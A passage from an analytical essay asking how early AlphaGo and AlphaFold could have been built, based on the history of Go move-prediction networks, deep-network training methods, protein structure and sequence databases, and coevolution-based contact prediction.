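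*Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) describes a way to learn to predict expert moves. The method treats each legal move as a team of features and the expert's choice as a win over the other teams, then calculates an Elo rating for each feature. Trained on only 652 games, it predicted 34.9% of expert moves. Coulom used it to guide a Monte Carlo search, as AlphaGo later did with its policy network.

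In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sutskever and Nair (2008) trained a neural network for the same task. It typically had one hidden layer with 15 filters, and it predicted 34.6% of moves. Combining several networks raised this to 36.9%, but the combination played Go no better than pattern matching had.

Two groups independently published much deeper networks in December 2014. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described a network with eight layers, and Maddison and colleagues used twelve.

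| System | Accuracy | Strength without search |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues, 2006 | 34% | 10–15 kyu, as estimated by people who played it |
| Coulom, 2007 | 34.9% | Not a strong player on its own |
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | 34.6%, or 36.9% combined | Too weak to play reasonably |
| Clark and Storkey, 2014 | 41.1% on professional games, 44.4% on internet games | About 4–5 kyu; won 85–91% against GNU Go |
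| Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | 55.2% | Won 97% against GNU Go |
| AlphaGo's policy network, 2016 | 57.0% | After self-play, won 85% against Pachi, a 2-dan program |

The systems learned from different collections of games, so small differences in accuracy mean little. A predictor can guide a search even when its first choice is wrong. The expert's move was among the top ten choices 76% of the time for Stern's system and 94% for Maddison's. A search limited to those ten moves would therefore have missed the expert's move four times as often with Stern's older system.

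Accuracy at predicting moves can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. Sutskever and Nair's network could see the previous moves, and its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without them, so much of its apparent skill came from knowing where the players had just moved. Clark and Storkey hid the previous moves from their networks. One of their smaller networks, with five layers, predicted only 36.8% of professional moves, about the same as the combined networks of 2008, but it beat GNU Go in roughly 70% of games.

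### Game records

A lack of human games probably didn't delay these networks. In 1994 Schraudolph and colleagues were already looking at games from the Internet Go Server, which supplied them in a computer-readable format. Their main difficulty was that players often resigned before a simple program could tell who had won. That makes it harder to train a network to judge positions, but not to predict the next move.

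Researchers first used much smaller collections of Go games. A neural network from 2002 learned from 25,000 moves, and a pattern-matching project in 2005 used 2,000 games. Stern and colleagues' 2006 collection contained about 45 million moves, compared with the 29.4 million positions DeepMind used for AlphaGo nine years later. They planned to expand their collection to a million games.

A shortage of data didn't limit the deep networks of 2014 either. Maddison's ten-layer network was only half a percentage point more accurate on its training games than on new ones, which suggested that a larger network could learn more from the same games. Clark and Storkey said their main limit was running time.

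### What made deep networks trainable

A network learns by passing corrections backwards from its output to its first layer. Each unit adds up its inputs and applies an activation function to the total. On the way back, the correction is multiplied by the slope of that function. The S-shaped logistic function common in early networks has a slope of at most 1/4. Over twelve layers, these slopes alone can shrink a correction by a factor of 4^12, or about 17 million, leaving almost no correction for the early layers to learn from.

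Researchers found several ways to reduce this problem:

- The rectifier, max(0, x), has a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs, so it passes corrections back at full strength. It became popular in the early 2010s.
- Better initialisation sets the network's random starting values according to the size of each layer, so that signals neither fade nor explode. Researchers worked out rules for this around 2010.
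- Batch normalisation, introduced in early 2015, keeps the average and spread of each layer's signals under control during training.
- Residual connections, introduced in December 2015, add a block's input to its output, giving x + f(x). Corrections can then travel back through x without passing through the block.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used rectifiers, but neither batch normalisation nor residual connections. Its policy network had 13 layers, which was shallow enough to train without them. AlphaGo Zero used both in 2017 to train much deeper networks.

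The better rules for initialisation were not essential at this depth. Maddison and colleagues drew all their starting values from the same range, and Clark and Storkey also used one fixed spread for every layer. Under a standard formula, a layer of rectifiers multiplies a signal's strength by about √(nσ²/2), where n is the number of inputs to each unit and σ is the spread of the starting values. For Clark and Storkey's larger layers, with 1,600 inputs and a spread of 0.01, the factor is 0.28. Their network still learned, even though the signal initially lost more than two-thirds of its strength at each of these layers.

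Even rectifiers may not have been essential. Clark and Storkey found them only "slightly more effective" than tanh, an older S-shaped function whose slope can reach 1. Convolution seems to have mattered more, since they found networks without it much harder to train and less accurate. But Schraudolph and colleagues had used convolution for Go twenty years earlier.

### The last part to arrive

By the end of 2014, programmers had deep networks that could suggest moves, but Go programs still had to judge positions by playing random games from them. Maddison and colleagues combined their network with a tree search, and the combined program won 87% of its games against the network alone. DeepMind's later tests of AlphaGo on a single machine show how much the 2014 programs still lacked.

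| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and play-outs | 2,890 |
| Policy network and play-outs | 2,416 |
| Value network and play-outs | 2,077 |
| Play-outs only | 1,457 |

Fan Hui's rating on this scale was 2,908. Without the value network, AlphaGo would have been rated 492 points below him and would have won about 6% of their games. The value network was the last major part to be developed, and AlphaGo could not have beaten professionals without it or some other large improvement.

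According to Maddison and colleagues, many people had been convinced that a program could not learn to evaluate Go positions, because adding one stone can change a position completely.

The value network had a similar design to the policy network, and DeepMind trained it in much the same way, so it did not depend on a new method for training deep networks. It did need a strong policy network to generate self-play games. Silver and colleagues found that training on these games instead of human games cut the value network's error on new positions from 0.37 to 0.234. A single evaluation was then nearly as accurate as a set of play-outs using the full policy network, and took 15,000 times less computing.

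The remaining techniques had already been published. The rule for adjusting the policy network after wins and losses dated from 1992. In 1996, a backgammon program cut play-outs short and used a learned evaluation instead. AlphaGo gave extra search to moves that the policy network rated as more probable, using a variant of a method published in 2011.

An earlier team would have needed a good policy network before it could train a good value network, which limits how quickly it could have worked. But training the value network need not have taken long, since DeepMind beat Fan Hui only ten months after Maddison and colleagues published their move predictor.

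### Could someone have combined the parts in 2008?

By 2008, researchers had tree search, learned move predictors that could guide it, convolutional networks for Go, and more than enough records of human games. GPUs had also just become practical for general-purpose computing. One explanation for the delay is that nobody combined these parts on a large enough scale. Another is that larger networks would have failed in 2008 because researchers did not yet know how to train them.

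Maddison and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the first explanation, because they trained networks of several sizes.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Widening the three-layer network from 16 filters to 128 raised its rating by about 665 Elo points, measured by its results against GNU Go. Deepening it from three layers to twelve added another 530. More than half of the improvement therefore came from widening a shallow network, which does not require the techniques that made very deep networks trainable.

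Modern training methods apparently did little for a small network. The smallest network in the table was about as wide as the one Sutskever and Nair trained in 2008 and had the benefit of rectifiers, but it was only 3 percentage points more accurate and lost nearly every game to GNU Go. Even those 3 points might have come from the choice of games, since Clark and Storkey's eight-layer design scored 3.3 points higher on internet games than on professional ones.

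A single consumer GPU could have trained the larger networks in 2008. Clark and Storkey used one from 2013 to train their five-layer network in about a day and their eight-layer network in four days. By the GPU price trend used earlier, a similarly priced card in 2008 would have taken four times as long, or about four days for the smaller network and sixteen for the larger. AlphaGo as a whole needed far more computing than this, but a small group could have discovered in 2008 that larger networks played much better.

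If one graphics card was enough, many university groups could have afforded the experiment, so a shortage of money is a less likely explanation for the six years between Sutskever and Nair's network and its successors. These groups probably lacked a good reason to try it. The small neural networks of 2008 were no better than pattern matching, while tree search was improving quickly and offered plenty of other things to work on.

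AlexNet gave Go researchers a reason to try large, deep networks in 2012, when it greatly outperformed other methods of recognising images. Maddison and colleagues cite that success as grounds for trying the same approach in Go. Two independent Go networks appeared in the same month of 2014, which also suggests that a change outside the field had prompted both groups.

A well-funded Go project might still have been the first to discover that larger networks were better, because with more people it could have routinely tested several sizes. But it might equally have spent the money on improving tree search, which would have looked safer in 2008. Sutskever's career shows that having the basic idea was not enough. He worked on the small network in 2008, and later on the twelve-layer network and AlphaGo.

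### An experiment that would help settle it

The evidence doesn't include the important case of a large network trained with the methods of 2008. Small networks performed poorly with both old and new training methods, and large networks performed well with new ones.

To fill the gap, someone could train Maddison's twelve-layer network with tanh or logistic units, the usual starting weights of the time, and only games available by 2008. An accuracy near 55% would suggest that the parts were ready but nobody had combined them at the right scale. If accuracy stayed below 40%, the later advances in training were probably necessary. The three-layer network with 128 filters should get the same test, because a team in 2008 could have started with a wide, shallow network even if deeper ones failed.

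Clark and Storkey ran part of this experiment when they compared rectifiers with tanh. Their result favours the view that large networks would have worked in 2008, but they reported it in a single sentence without figures, and the rest of their training used 2014 methods.

In a full test, the policy network would have to do more than predict moves. It would also have to generate self-play games good enough to train a value network, and the two networks would have to work together in a search. Even a successful test would probably overstate slightly what researchers could have done in 2008, because anyone running it today would already know that large networks work.

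## Whether the protein data existed earlier

Unlike a Go program, which can generate its own games, AlphaFold had to learn from data that biologists had collected over decades, mostly for other purposes. A well-funded team in 2005 would have had much less of this data, so how early accurate prediction was possible depends on how much of it AlphaFold needed.

### Two kinds of data

AlphaFold learns to predict a protein's structure mainly from an alignment of related sequences, which carries the coevolution signal, rather than from a single sequence. The measured structures in the Protein Data Bank serve as the correct answers in training.

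A shortage of structures would make the network worse at predicting all proteins, while a shortage of sequences would mainly hurt it on proteins with few known relatives.

*PDB Statistics*, from RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps run the archive, gives the number of entries at the end of each year. Many entries repeat a protein already there, so RCSB PDB also groups sequences that are at least 95% identical and counts each group once. A stricter count uses a 70% threshold.

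| Year | All entries | Distinct chains, 95% | Distinct chains, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 507 | 232 | 206 |
| 2000 | 13,583 | 5,254 | 4,338 |
| 2010 | 69,486 | 29,583 | 25,158 |
| 2018 | 147,330 | 59,932 | 48,481 |

The number of distinct protein chains, grouped at 95% sequence identity, grew 23-fold in the 1990s but only doubled between 2010 and 2018. AlphaFold's training set included structures released up to April 2018.

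Sequence databases grew much faster. *ProteinNet* (AlQuraishi, 2019) reconstructs the data that were public just before each CASP from 2006 to 2016. Its sequences include metagenomic ones, obtained by sequencing all the DNA in an environmental sample, such as soil or seawater, without separating the organisms first.

| Start of CASP | Structures | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 34,557 | 4.8 million |
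| May 2008 | 48,087 | 15.8 million |
| May 2010 | 60,350 | 24.7 million |
| May 2012 | 73,116 | 63.5 million |
| May 2014 | 87,573 | 174 million |
| May 2016 | 104,059 | 332 million |

Over the decade, the number of structures tripled while the number of sequences grew 69-fold, doubling about every 20 months. By 2020, AlphaFold could also search a purpose-built collection of 2.2 billion sequences. This growth rate is only weak evidence about earlier growth, but if the number of sequences had grown equally fast before 2006, there would have been about half a million at the end of 2000 and several thousand at the end of 1990.

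### Training on a small part of the archive

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) describe a rebuilt version of AlphaFold that anyone can train. Trained on about 132,000 distinct protein chains and a set of predicted structures, it matched the original's accuracy. They then trained it from scratch on random samples of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains.

Accuracy here is measured with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well distances between nearby parts of the predicted protein match the measured structure. lDDT scores don't convert directly into GDT_TS, but the fully trained OpenFold reached 0.90, so a successful early project would have needed roughly that score.

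With 10,000 protein chains, the network's accuracy passed 0.81 after 7,000 training steps. With the full archive, it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps, before the later stages of training. Accuracy fell gradually with smaller samples, to 0.64 with 1,000 chains.

The first AlphaFold had a median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the 2020 design needs 100 times less data than its predecessor, which is probably an overestimate. The 0.64 comes from CAMEO, a continuously running test that, according to AlQuraishi, focuses on proteins with known folds, while CASP includes many new ones. The size of the first AlphaFold's training set is also unclear. Ahdritz and colleagues put it at more than 100,000 chains, but *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* gives 29,427 structures after filtering out similar ones, which would make the reduction about 30-fold. Even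 so, a better design can clearly make up for a large shortage of structures.

A harder problem is that all the small runs stopped when accuracy first levelled off. Full training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, and the network reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. Stopping early made the experiments practical, but it leaves open whether 10,000 chains would be enough to get from 0.81 to 0.90. The full-data network was at about the same level early in training and later reached 0.90. But a network that trains much longer on 10,000 structures might memorise them, as AlphaGo's value network did with human games. The short runs also failed to learn some of the rarer local structures in proteins.

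### Learning from predicted structures

An earlier team could have supplemented its measured structures through self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network mainly on measured structures and used it to predict the structures of 355,993 other sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the Protein Data Bank. They gave the new network cropped proteins and alignments with fewer sequences to keep it from just reproducing the first network's predictions.

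Jumper and colleagues report that this improved accuracy considerably, although the network was highly accurate without it. The method turns sequences, which are plentiful, into extra training examples. It works only if the first network's confident predictions are mostly right, and a network trained on 1,000 chains might not be accurate enough.

OpenFold's small runs skipped this step, which put them at a disadvantage. The full run used predicted structures from DeepMind's finished AlphaFold, which no earlier team could have had. The gap between 0.81 and 0.90 therefore doesn't measure the effect of having fewer structures.

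### When the archive was large enough

The next table matches each of OpenFold's samples to the first year-end at which the Protein Data Bank held that many distinct chains.

| Chains in the sample | Year reached, 95% count | Year reached, 70% count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1994 | 1995 |
| 2,000 | 1997 | 1997 |
| 2,500 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 5,000 | 2000 | 2001 |
| 10,000 | 2004 | 2005 |
| 17,000 | 2007 | 2007 |

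RCSB PDB also counts the distinct proteins with a known structure by their entries in UniProt, the main protein sequence database, and this gives the same years as the 95% count.

By this estimate, enough structures for the 0.81 result existed in 2004, three to seven years before a $10 million machine could have trained AlphaFold under the tenfold allowance used earlier. The date moves only to 2007 if the full result requires 17,000 chains, and to 2011 if it requires 30,000.

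But OpenFold's samples differ from the old archive in two ways. The chains came with modern alignments, whereas a team in 2004 would have had far fewer related sequences for each protein, both in training and in prediction. The samples were also drawn at random from a modern archive, so they included kinds of protein whose structures nobody had measured by 2004.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested how much variety matters by removing whole categories of shape from the training data. Accuracy was 0.57 when they kept 2,000 chains from only 5% of the categories called topologies, compared with 0.64 for 1,000 chains chosen at random. Accuracy was 0.79 with half of the topologies and 0.81 with all of them. So 10,000 chains from 2004 would probably have been less useful than 10,000 from today's archive, unless the old archive already covered most of the common shapes.

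Other results show that the network can generalize somewhat beyond its training data. A version trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices scored 0.69 on the standard test, even though many proteins also contain flat sheets. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold retrained without the alternative shapes some proteins can take. That version predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly but failed on proteins that switch between very different folds.

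### Did the archive already contain most shapes?

In 2005, Zhang and Skolnick argued in *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB* that the Protein Data Bank (PDB) already held enough structures to solve the problem, at least for proteins with a single domain (a compact unit that folds by itself). The PDB held about 23,000 structures at the end of 2003. The share of new entries with a previously unseen fold had fallen from 27% in 1995 to 5% in 2001.

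One study searched 3,575 representative proteins for structures similar to those of 1,489 single-domain proteins of 41 to 200 residues. It found a match for every protein, even with the target's close relatives excluded. On average, the match covered 82% of the protein and differed from the true structure by 2.5 Å. A modelling program called TASSER then cut the matching structures into fragments, rearranged them and filled in the gaps. The resulting models had an average error of 2.25 Å over the whole chain, and 97% were within 4 Å.

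However, Zhang and Skolnick found the matches by comparing the library with each target's true structure, which someone making a real prediction doesn't have. When they searched using the sequence instead, they got a usable model for about two-thirds of the targets, counting anything within 6.5 Å as usable. Part of the difficulty was that targets and their best matches shared only 13% of their residues. Their program could find a correct fold for more than 90% of proteins but aligned the sequence with it correctly for only about 62%.

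This result indicates that the old archive was a better training set than its size would imply, because it already contained something similar to nearly every small protein. Training on it would have exposed a network to most of the common arrangements of helices and sheets. But the result does not show that anyone could have solved structure prediction in 2005. Researchers still lacked a way to get from a sequence to the right arrangement. AlphaFold's network does this with the help of an alignment. The study also provides little evidence about large proteins with several domains.

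### How many relatives a protein needs

AlphaFold needs surprisingly few related sequences to predict a structure accurately. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, counting near-identical ones as less than one each. Beyond about 100, more sequences helped only a little. They suggest that the network uses the alignment to find the rough shape and can then refine the details without it.

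AlphaFold's developers also repeated their CASP predictions without the two large metagenomic collections. Removing either one reduced the average GDT_TS by less than a point, because the two largely overlap. Removing both reduced it by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, so the median probably fell by less than the average. AlphaFold might therefore have come close to a median of 90 without metagenomic data. But the remaining databases dated from 2018 to 2020 and were far larger than anything available ten years earlier.

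Older methods needed many more relatives. In *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data* (Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues, 2017), the measure of an alignment is

Nf = number of distinct sequences ÷ √(length of the protein),

where sequences that are more than 80% identical count as one. They tested 27 families of known structure with progressively fewer sequences and found that good models needed an Nf of about 64. For a protein of 200 residues, that means about 900 distinct sequences, or 30 times AlphaFold's lower threshold.

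They then looked at 5,211 protein families that had no known structure and no relative similar enough to copy from. In 2015, ordinary databases held enough sequences for 8% of these families. Adding metagenomic sequences raised this to 25%, and they produced models for 614 families, 137 of which had folds not in the Protein Data Bank.

Many more of these families already had enough sequences by AlphaFold's standard. About two-thirds had an Nf of at least 4, or 57 distinct sequences for a 200-residue protein. The older standard requires 30 times as many sequences, and the databases take about eight years to grow that much. If each family grows at the same rate as the databases, one that only just met the older standard in 2015 would have met AlphaFold's in about 2007. The true date is probably earlier for many families, because new sequences are often near-copies of old ones and add few distinct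 sequences.

### Tests with old sequence databases

Three groups have measured the effect directly by going back to archived databases.

*3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence* (2011) examines when structures could first have been predicted from coevolution. It repeats its predictions with successive releases of Pfam, a collection of protein families. Errors generally fell as the families grew, though not with every release, and the date when the error dropped below 4 Å varied a lot between families. The errors are for the best of 400 candidate structures for each protein, chosen by comparison with the known structure, so a real prediction would have been less accurate.

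The other two studies were about distinguishing real contacts between proteins from accidents of crystal packing, a different problem that also requires alignments. *Protein interface classification by evolutionary analysis* required each protein to have at least ten distinct relatives that were at least 50% identical to it. In one test collection, 27% of proteins met this standard with the UniProt database of 2003, and 65% did with the 2012 version. AlphaFold can use much more distant relatives, so these figures probably understate how many proteins it could have handled.

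*Accurate Classification of Biological and non-Biological Interfaces in Protein Crystal Structures* used a stricter test, which required at least as many distinct sequences as the protein has residues. For any protein longer than 100 residues, that is more sequences than AlphaFold needs. In the paper's collection, 78% of the proteins passed with databases from 2011, and 92% with those from 2016.

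The proteins in these two collections all had known structures, and biologists tend to study such proteins and their relatives heavily. The hardest CASP targets usually have fewer relatives. Sequence data seem to have been adequate for most well-studied proteins by about 2011, and for the typical hard target a few years later.

None of these experiments limited structures and sequences at the same time. AlQuraishi's datasets would allow such a test because they include alignments made only from the sequences available at each date. Someone could train OpenFold on the data from May 2006, test it on that year's CASP targets, and repeat this for each later round. At the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, a short run of 1,500 hours would cost about $4,500 and a full one about $150,000. The best teams scored between roughly 30 and 40 on the hardest targets in most of those rounds, so even a score of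 70 with the 2006 data would show that better methods could have made a large difference at the time.

### Could money have brought the data forward?

Lupas and colleagues estimate that the public data behind AlphaFold cost "many billions of dollars", which allows a very rough estimate of the cost of a measured structure. If they mean $5–20 billion, and most of it went on structures, each of the 175,000 entries cost between $30,000 and $115,000 on average. A $10 million grant would have paid for about 90 to 350 structures, which is too few to matter.

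If funders had doubled the world's output of distinct structures from the start of 1995, the archive would have passed 10,000 chains in 2001 instead of 2004. The extra structures, about 5,300 of them, would have cost $150–600 million. This spending probably wouldn't have produced accurate prediction any sooner, because computing would have held a project back until at least 2007.

Choosing proteins unlike those already in the archive might have been better value, since variety mattered so much in OpenFold's tests. But such proteins can be hard to measure. The Protein Structure Initiative, a large American programme, originally aimed to solve at least one structure in each unsolved protein family. Ovchinnikov and colleagues say that this proved extremely challenging, and that their computer models met the original goal for 614 families "at a fraction of the cost".

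Buying sequences early would have been poor value because sequencing technology was improving even faster than computer chips. On the trend from 2006 to 2016, collecting ten times as many sequences by every date would have put the databases about five and a half years ahead. No prediction project could have paid for that. Most of the growth came from people sequencing DNA for other reasons, so a prediction project could have had the same data free by waiting.

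A small project could have tried to sequence only the samples most likely to contain missing relatives. *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction* supports this approach, arguing that more sequences do not generally lead to more structures. It cites Ovchinnikov's study, which predicted structures for 614 families from more than 2 billion sequences, an ocean study that added 27 families from 97 million, and a later study that predicted structures for 1,044 from 4.25 billion. Each study yielded about 0.3 families per million sequences, so the returns look steady rather than diminishing. But the ocean study solved families that the much larger collection had missed, which suggests that the choice of sample matters.

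Money would have helped most with collecting and preparing data that already existed. DeepMind's team used a custom collection of 2.2 billion sequences assembled from public sources. Other teams at CASP in 2018 had not made full use of such sources. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* describes adding a large metagenomic database to its system only after the competition, when the team noticed that some rivals had used one. Making alignments for every known structure also takes a lot of computing, and in 2019 AlQuraishi knew of no public collection of alignments good enough for structure prediction. A few programmers with a computing budget could have made one years earlier.

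## Which ideas behind AlphaFold existed earlier

Even with enough structures and sequences, an early team would have needed a way to predict a protein's shape from aligned sequences. By 1994 researchers had tried both neural networks and correlated mutations, but the two did not work well together until the mid-2010s.

### Early neural networks and correlated mutations

In *Predicting the secondary structure of globular proteins using neural network models* (1988), Qian and Sejnowski trained a network to label each residue as part of a helix, part of a sheet or neither. It labelled 64.3% of residues correctly in proteins unrelated to its training examples, more than earlier methods did. Sejnowski later worked on the 1994 Go network that learned from self-play.

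Knowing which residues form helices and sheets does not show how those pieces pack together. Bohr and colleagues applied neural networks to three-dimensional structure in 1990, when the Protein Data Bank held only about 230 distinct chains.

In 1994 researchers published at least four papers on finding protein contacts from positions that mutate together, including one by Göbel, Sander, Schneider and Valencia. A similar method had already worked well for RNA, a molecule related to DNA. *Using Sequence Alignments to Predict Protein Structure and Stability With High Accuracy* (Lapedes, Giraud and Jarzynski, 2012) explains why the approach worked poorly for proteins. The units of RNA mostly pair off, so each pair can be studied alone, but a residue in a protein usually interacts with several others.

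### How a third position creates a false contact

The early methods scored each pair of positions separately. A typical score is the mutual information,

MI = Σ f(a, b) ln [f(a, b) ÷ (f(a) f(b))],

where f(a, b) is the share of related proteins with residue a at one position and b at the other, and f(a) and f(b) are the shares for each residue alone. The score is zero if the two positions vary independently.

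Suppose that position A in a protein touches position B, and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. For simplicity, suppose also that each position can hold only two kinds of residue, equally often, and that touching positions hold the same kind in 90% of related proteins. If A affects C only through B, A and C will hold the same kind in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of proteins. Ranking pairs by how often they match would then place A and C, which don't touch, above a real contact that matches in only 75% of proteins.

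Longer chains of contacts have the same effect. Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, point out that many weak indirect routes can add up to a strong correlation between two positions that have no strong direct link to anything. Collecting more sequences does not remove this misleading correlation, because it is really present in the sequences, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of it.

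### Removing the indirect links

The solution was to model all the positions together. Direct coupling analysis, which Weigt and colleagues introduced, gives every possible sequence a probability:

P(A₁, …, A_L) = (1/Z) exp[Σ e_ij(A_i, A_j) + Σ h_i(A_i)]

Here A_i is the residue at position i, h_i is that position's preference for each residue, and e_ij is the direct coupling between positions i and j. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of the many models that could reproduce the observed frequencies of residues and residue pairs, this one has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond those frequencies.

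One way to fit the model is to start with all the couplings at zero and calculate how often each pair of residues should appear. The method then raises a pair's coupling if the pair is more common in the real alignment than in the model, lowers it if the pair is less common, and repeats until the frequencies match. In the example, the A–B and B–C couplings already produce the 82% match between A and C, so the A–C coupling stays at zero. Ranking pairs by coupling instead of correlation therefore removes the false contact.

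Weigt and colleagues applied the method to 2,546 pairs of bacterial signalling proteins. Of the 32 most strongly correlated pairs of positions, only 9 also had a strong direct coupling. Their calculation was too slow to cover all 212 positions in the alignment, so they analysed 60.

EVfold, described in *3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence*, used a much faster approximation. It put the correlations in a large matrix and inverted it, which gives all the couplings at once. In the three-position example, the entry for A and C in the inverted matrix is zero. According to *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families*, PSICOV, another method of the period, also estimates an inverse matrix but assumes that most of its entries are zero.

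In a test on 15 proteins from large families, EVfold used no known structures as templates. For 12 of them, its top-ranked model was within 2.7–4.8 Å of the real structure over at least three-quarters of the chain. Even with perfectly correct contacts instead of predicted ones, the error was 1.9–4.2 Å. A better statistical model alone would therefore not have brought EVfold close to the 0.96 Å that AlphaFold reached in 2020.

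### The same model in 2002

Lapedes, Giraud and Jarzynski had applied this mathematics to real proteins by 2002. Their manuscript, which they posted again in 2012 to make it easier to find, uses the same formula with different symbols. Lapedes, Giraud and two other colleagues had also presented the method at a 1997 conference, with tests on simulated proteins.

The 2002 work covered eleven protein families, each with 236 to 2,507 sequences. On average, its first fifty predicted contacts were more accurate than those from what the researchers considered the best published method. Fitting the model took 40–60 hours per family on one 1 GHz processor, and the researchers had made little effort to speed it up.

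These were short stretches of protein, with 24 to 81 positions. A protein of 160 positions has about eight times as many pairs as one of 57. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, the larger protein would have taken two or three weeks on the same computer. A university group with a few ordinary machines could have done that, so a lack of money or computing power doesn't explain why the method didn't catch on until 2009.

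A shortage of sequences is a better explanation. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and the model needs 400 numbers for each pair to cover every combination of residues, so it must estimate about two million numbers from one family. Lapedes and colleagues said that the number of available sequences limited their method, and suggested producing new ones through artificial evolution in the laboratory. A well-funded project could have tried this, though probably for only a few families.

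Tests of EVfold on old databases suggest that the method would have worked earlier for some proteins. With the roughly 600 sequences available in 1999, its best candidate structure for the bacterial protein CheY had an error of 3.3 Å. For the human protein Ras, the error fell below 4 Å with the roughly 1,200 sequences available in 2002. A third protein needed about 5,000 sequences, which were not available until 2008 or 2009.

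Wider use of the method in 2002 would therefore have produced rough structures for some large protein families. It would have helped little with the hardest CASP targets, which usually have too few known relatives for this kind of method.

### Deep networks and the 2018 result

Statistical models treat each protein family separately, so they cannot use what researchers know about other proteins. A neural network can learn from thousands of solved structures which patterns of couplings usually indicate contacts. Two groups tried deep networks for this in 2012, but one network stopped improving at about ten layers, and the other scored each pair of residues independently.

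The big improvement came from RaptorX-Contact, which Wang, Sun and colleagues built at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and described in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2016). It treats the table of residue pairs as an image and labels every pair as touching or not. One residual network runs along the chain, and a second runs over the table of pairs, which includes the couplings from a statistical model. Because the second network processes many pairs together, it can learn the shapes that contacts tend to form in the table.

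The next table gives the share of predicted contacts that were correct, counting as many predictions for each protein as it has residues. It includes only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence, which are the most informative about the protein's overall shape.

| Method | 150 families, many of them large | 105 CASP targets from 2014 | 76 hard CAMEO targets |
|---|---|---|---|
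| PSICOV | 37% | 19% | 13% |
| EVfold | 39% | 19% | 13% |
| CCMpred, a later statistical model | 45% | 23% | 15% |
| MetaPSICOV, a small neural network | 58% | 35% | 25% |
| RaptorX-Contact | 74% | 55% | 42% |

RaptorX-Contact used only some of the inputs that MetaPSICOV did, so the improvement came mainly from the network. The improvement was proportionally largest on proteins with fewer relatives. The lead was smaller in the 2016 CASP blind test. According to *Prediction of Structures and Interactions from Genome Information* (2017), RaptorX's score for contacts on the hardest targets was 7.6% better than the next server's.

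The next step was to predict distances instead of contacts. A contact map records only whether two residues are within 8 Å of each other, while a table of distances almost completely determines the protein's shape. Xu, who had also led the work on RaptorX-Contact, divided distances into 25 ranges in *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* (2018) and trained a similar network to predict the probability of each. Standard software then built 3D models that fitted the predictions.

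Xu tested this on 37 hard targets from the 2016 competition, counting a fold as correct if it scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correct folds out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Contacts from CCMpred | 0 |
| Contacts from MetaPSICOV | 2 |
| Contacts from Xu's earlier network | 10 |
| Best groups in the 2016 competition | 11 |
| Distances from Xu's new network | 21 |

Building the models for all 37 proteins took four hours on a computer with 20 processors, not counting the time to prepare the inputs. Xu lists several earlier attempts to predict distances, including one with a neural network whose predictions were too inaccurate to give good structures.

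DeepMind used the same basic approach for the first AlphaFold, which did much better than its rivals in 2018. On the hardest targets, its total score relative to the average entrant was 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. But Xu had independently developed a similar system and entered it in the same competition, so DeepMind's lead came more from executing the approach well than from having a unique idea.

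The residual network, published in December 2015, was probably the last major idea behind AlphaFold's 2018 result. Wang and colleagues applied it to proteins within nine months, and AlphaFold competed about two and a half years after it was published. That left little time for a lack of money to delay the result, unless an older kind of network would have been enough.

An ordinary convolutional network might have produced some of the improvement a few years earlier. One group used such a network at CASP in 2016 but had switched to a residual network by 2018. Depth probably mattered more for proteins than for Go. If each layer combines points up to two places away, five layers can pass information halfway across a Go board, but passing it halfway across the table for a 300-residue protein would take 75 layers. Filters that skip over points, which Xu's network used, can reduce that number,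 so a determined team could perhaps have managed with fewer. Judging by published ideas, a system close to the 2018 AlphaFold was possible by 2016 and a weaker one perhaps by 2013.

### What was new in 2020

The 2020 AlphaFold depended much less on earlier work in structure prediction than the 2018 version did. It took the aligned sequences as input instead of couplings from a statistical model. DeepMind also trained it to predict hidden residues in the alignment, which taught it how positions vary together. Direct coupling analysis had shown that alignments contain enough information to find a fold, but AlphaFold no longer needed its formula. An earlier start on that mathematics would therefore have helped the 2018 system more than the 2020 one.

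Several of AlphaFold's general methods came from other parts of machine learning. Attention, which lets a network select the parts of its input to combine, became the basis of language models after the transformer appeared in 2017. Filling in hidden words became a standard way to train those models in 2018. AlphaFold was also trained on its own confident predictions, a technique called self-distillation that resembles a method for image recognition published in 2019.

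DeepMind designed other parts specifically for proteins. One is the triangle step, which updates the network's information about residues i and j by going through every third residue k:

new information for (i, j) = Σ_k a(i, k) × b(j, k),

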